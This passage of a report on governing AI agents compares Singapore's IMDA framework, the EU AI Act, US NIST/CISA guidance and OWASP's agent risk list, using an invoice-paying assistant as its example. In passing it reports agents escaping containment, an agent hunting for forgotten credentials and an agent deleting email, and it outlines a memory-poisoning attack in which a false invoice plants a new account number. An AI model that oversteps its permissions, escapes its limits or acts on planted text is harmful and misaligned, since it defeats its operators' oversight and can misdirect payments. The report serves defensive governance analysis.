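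*Of, for, and by the People* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) objects that people would use such artificial persons to escape their own liability. The accounts firm could let its assistant take every risk, and if Harlow or another supplier won a case, the defendant would have no money to pay them. Penalties influence companies because they affect the people who own and run them. It is also unclear which program would be the person, since thousands of copies of the same model can run at once and each may last only a few hours.

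A law could require every agent to have its own fund for paying claims. If the firm supplied the money and got back whatever remained, it would have some reason to prevent losses, but only up to the size of the fund. With £30,000 in the fund and no other liability, the email rule would save the firm £1,200 a year and cost it £2,000, so the firm still wouldn't install it.

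## What do governments and standards require of organisations that run agents?

Liability gives firms a reason to be careful but doesn't specify what precautions to take. Governments and industry bodies have started to do that, mostly through advice. The EU's AI Act contains binding rules, but it reserves its strictest duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, which don't include paying invoices. Singapore and the United States have published voluntary guidance on agents.

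Guidance can still have legal consequences. If the accounts firm's assistant emailed every supplier's bank details to a stranger, the suppliers' lawyers could use the firm's failure to follow published advice as evidence of carelessness.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched a guide for organisations that run agents on 22 January 2026. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, it was the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The current text is version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the country's media and technology regulator published in May after more than 60 companies had commented. It has four parts, which IMDA calls dimensions:

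- Assess and limit the risks in advance, by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's tools and freedom.
- Make people accountable, by dividing up responsibility and requiring approval for significant actions.
- Use technical controls, test the agent before launch and monitor it afterwards.
- Help users act responsibly, by telling them what the agent can do and training those who supervise it.

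IMDA recommends least privilege for tools and prefers limits enforced in software to instructions in a prompt. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have. IMDA also suggests asking whether the job needs an agent, since ordinary software with fixed steps is sometimes better.

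The accounts assistant would be high-risk under IMDA's risk assessment because it makes payments, which are hard to reverse, and reads email from outsiders. IMDA advises against using an unmodified version of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, in any system that handles financial transactions.

#### Approval checkpoints

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and lets users add other checkpoints. It lists payments among the irreversible actions, but elsewhere it describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. The accounts firm could therefore follow the framework whether or not the bookkeeper approves every payment.

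One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can set these limits. Dayos, which sells business automation software, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. It handles another 30% only after an engineer approves, and doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The tiers are sensible, but the boundary between them looks unclear. Dayos treats access requests as low risk and changes to permissions as high risk, though granting someone access often means changing their permissions.

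IMDA also wants organisations to check the people who approve an agent's actions. It suggests tracking how often they reject or change those actions and how quickly they respond, because a low rejection rate or a very short response time may mean that they have stopped reading the requests. These figures are easy to collect, but a low rejection rate is as ambiguous here as it was for Claude Code's users, so the firm would still need to test the bookkeeper with false payments.

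IMDA advises organisations to block an action if nobody is available to approve it. The accounts firm would need a second approver for the bookkeeper's holidays, or its suppliers would wait two weeks to be paid.

#### Who does what

IMDA divides responsibility within an organisation among four groups. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams defend them, and users follow the rules and report problems. In the accounts firm, the owner and the bookkeeper would have to cover all four roles, so the person who sets the limits might also be the one who finds them inconvenient.

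IMDA recommends that contracts with outside suppliers specify who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the organisation should reconsider whether it can accept the risk. A bank can negotiate such terms, but a firm paying £40 a month for an assistant probably can't. It would have to choose another product or restrict what the assistant can access.

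Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

#### Terminal 3's payroll agent

Another case study comes close to the accounts assistant. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has an agent that runs its monthly payroll, including salaries, compulsory contributions and expense claims. IMDA describes these safeguards:

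1. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential to the agent. It sets out which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer.
2. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that other software can't read. The agent sees only reference codes for employees and general reasons why a claim needs attention.
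3. The sealed environment checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it.
4. A tamper-proof log records each step, including the blocked ones.

The ceiling is the total of base salaries plus a margin. If salaries come to £50,000 and the margin is 5%, the agent can transfer at most £52,500. An attacker couldn't empty the company's account, but false expense claims worth up to £2,500 might get through if each one fitted the permitted categories and amounts.

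The accounts firm could copy the best part of this design without special hardware. Every Monday the bookkeeper could sign a list of payees and a total for the week, and the harness could block any payment outside those limits. But there is little evidence of how well Terminal 3's version works. The company sells this kind of privacy technology, and IMDA reports no figures for errors or blocked attacks.

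### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The *EU AI Act FAQ* gives the official position that the Act's existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". An organisation's duties therefore depend mainly on what its agent is for.

Suppose the accounts firm has an office in Dublin and asks its assistant to rank the applicants for a bookkeeping job. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so both the provider, roughly the company that built and sold the assistant, and the firm as deployer would have duties:

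- Human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The firm must give this job to someone with the necessary training and authority.
- Record-keeping. The system must log events automatically, and the firm must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- Careful use. The firm must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents and tell applicants that it uses such a system.

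A breach of these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The firm also can't avoid the duties by having the bookkeeper make the final choice. Arthur Cox explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to exclude a system from that category.

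The legal minimum of six months is a short time to keep logs. Anthropic discovered one of its models' January break-ins in August, about seven months later. By then, a deployer that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the evidence.

#### When the duties start

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In the spring, the EU's Council and Parliament provisionally agreed to amend the Act, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*. Under the revised timetable, the duties would apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* describes both dates as "subject to the final legislative outcome", so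 firms should check them against the amended Act.

A late start is particularly awkward for agents because a firm that buys an assistant today will probably have replaced its model several times by December 2027, and the people who chose the assistant's original permissions may have left.

#### Is a general-purpose agent high-risk?

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. An assistant that only pays invoices is easy to classify this way, but many companies sell agents for almost any office task, and lawyers disagree about how the Act applies to them.

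A provider can argue that its agent isn't intended for recruitment, even if somebody could use it that way. If possible use were enough, nearly every general-purpose assistant would be high-risk, and the provider of a tool that people mostly use to arrange meetings would have to meet rules designed for hiring software.

On the other hand, "any office task" includes sorting job applications. If vague advertising kept an agent out of the high-risk category, providers would have a reason to be vague. A provider that wants to avoid the duties could exclude the listed uses in its terms and, ideally, make the agent refuse them.

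The answer matters because the Act can turn a deployer into a provider. If the seller has ruled out recruitment and the firm uses the assistant for it anyway, the firm takes on the provider's duties, including designing the oversight and logging. A small firm that rents its assistant has almost no chance of meeting those duties.

Unlike ordinary software, an agent can end up doing a high-risk task that nobody chose. If the owner asks the assistant to "find someone to cover the desk in August", it might collect applications and rank them. A rule in the harness that blocks tools for reading applications would prevent this more reliably than a sentence in the seller's terms forbidding it.

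The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may settle some of these arguments. DLA Piper (2026) lists multi-purpose systems among its key questions about the draft, and notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines will still matter in practice because, according to Addleshaw Goddard, national regulators are expected to follow them.

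### The United States

Congress has not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI, and the federal guidance on agents is voluntary. Much of it comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but doesn't enforce them. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity.

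NIST is also planning a practical guide to agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed to build example systems with commercial products and publish the details. They focus on agents inside organisations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The guide would therefore help the accounts firm give its assistant a separate login, but it would not help a shop such as Amazon recognise a stranger's shopping agent.

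Booth and colleagues also asked the public how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. This is probably the hardest question in the project, and recommending least privilege in a standard is not enough to answer it.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, draws on the replies. It warns against giving agents a person's password, long-lived keys or broad access, all of which were bad practice before agents existed. It also warns that an agent may search for forgotten credentials, as the one at PocketOS did. NIST recommends short-lived credentials that work only for a particular service and task, and cautions against relying too much on approval prompts. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

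#### Guidance on agents that break their limits

The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins showed that companies also need a plan for agents that get out. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents, but suggest that deployers may use them too.

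Their technical advice includes least privilege, a strict whitelist of network addresses, separate infrastructure for each job and a fast way to shut agents down. Organisations should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the setup. After an incident, organisations should tell affected parties and the government, and strengthen the containment before restarting anything. The advice to define in advance what counts as an incident or a near miss is especially useful, because OpenAI's staff saw early signs of trouble in May but didn't stop the July attack.

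The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. An unauthorised payment can qualify. But if the accounts assistant pays a stranger because of text in an invoice, the payment doesn't count, because the agencies treat the attacker's text as an instruction. A firm that copied this definition into its own reporting rules would need another category for such attacks.

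#### The White House accord

The companies that build the leading models made separate promises on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI of every kind (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

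The companies will therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards come out. That may be harmless if the auditors start work later, but a company could choose an auditor and agree on a narrow scope before seeing the standards. The commitments are also voluntary, and a good audit would depend on access to logs, staff and the monitoring systems.

### OWASP's list of agent risks

Security teams often work from industry lists instead of government texts. OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software risks, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025:

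1. Goal hijacking, in which planted text redirects the agent
2. Misuse of permitted tools
3. Abuse of identities and privileges
4. Compromised tools or components from suppliers
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Poisoning of the agent's memory or context
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Failures that spread from one agent or system to others
9. Exploitation of people's trust in an agent
10. Rogue agents that depart from their purpose

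The list is most useful for finding risks that a firm has overlooked, such as memory poisoning. If the accounts assistant keeps notes between sessions, a false invoice in March could make it record a new account number for Harlow Paper. In April it could use that number for a genuine invoice, and the April email would contain no attack to detect.

A firm could reasonably use both OWASP's list and the US agencies' guidance, since the list covers attacks better and the guidance gives more detail on what to do after an agent has broken its limits without an attacker.

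### How the texts compare

| Text | Tool limits | Approval | Monitoring | Named responsibility | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Least privilege, preferably in software | For high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Logs, alerts and regular audits | Roles for internal teams and suppliers | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No specific rule | People must be able to override and stop the system | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Provider, deployer and trained overseers | Fines |
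| NIST, NSA and CISA | Least privilege and a network whitelist | Checks before restarting after an incident | Continuous, with secure monitors | Plans for responding and reporting | None |
| OWASP | Least privilege | For high-impact actions | Logs and detection of unusual behaviour | No division of roles | None |

The Act is the only text with fines attached, and it has no specific rule on an agent's tools. An employer could meet its oversight and logging duties for a recruitment agent and still give the agent a login with permission to delete the personnel database. The Act does require high-risk systems to be secure and accurate. Regulators could interpret that to include least privilege, but they haven't yet had to decide whether it does.

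### Do the rules change practice?

Singapore's case studies show that some organisations already work in the way IMDA recommends, but they are weak evidence that the framework caused this. GovTech, the government's technology agency, began its cautious rollout of coding agents in October 2025, three months before the framework came out. It started with its own staff and low-risk systems, and didn't let the agents connect to outside tools. IMDA also collected good examples from organisations that volunteered them, so firms that tried the same measures and gave up would be missing from the case studies.

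There is better information about developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agents. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public documents and correspondence with the developers. They found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 entries, and most of these gaps concerned safety and how agents interact with other systems.

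The safety results were poor:

- 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from the developer's own safety tests.
- 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders.
- Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four came with any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

These figures measure disclosure, and a developer may run good tests without publishing them. But a firm that buys an agent can't use results it never sees. IMDA tells organisations to ask their suppliers about an agent's capabilities and data handling, and the index suggests that many suppliers haven't volunteered much. Buyers also need to know which protections to turn on, because Zhu and colleagues found that nearly half of the confirmed protections in coding agents are off by default.

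The index can't show whether the rules work, because it describes products at the end of 2025, before Singapore's framework, the US guidance or the accord existed. A later edition could show that developers disclose more, but customer demand or the July break-ins might also have caused that.

There is even less evidence about deployers. Security companies often survey their customers, but people who buy security products aren't typical, and the companies have a commercial interest in the results. A sound survey would choose organisations at random, include small ones and ask about specific facts, such as whether the agent has its own login and when someone last tested the stop button. No survey of this kind seems to have compared organisations before and after any of these texts appeared.

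The EU's delay offers a chance to do better. Researchers could measure how many organisations have a tested stop control, both for high-risk agents and for others, before and after December 2027. They could then estimate the effect of the law as

effect = (H₂ − H₁) − (O₂ − O₁),

where H is the share among high-risk agents, O is the share among other agents, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. Suppose the share rises from 30% to 70% for recruitment agents and from 25% to 45% for invoice agents. The law's effect would be about 20 percentage points, because the invoice agents improved by 20 points without it.

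This estimate would be too low if firms prepared early or applied the same controls to all their agents. It would also measure only whether the controls exist. To find out whether they prevent harm, researchers would need reliable counts of incidents, but many organisations have little reason to report incidents such as a payment sent to the wrong account.
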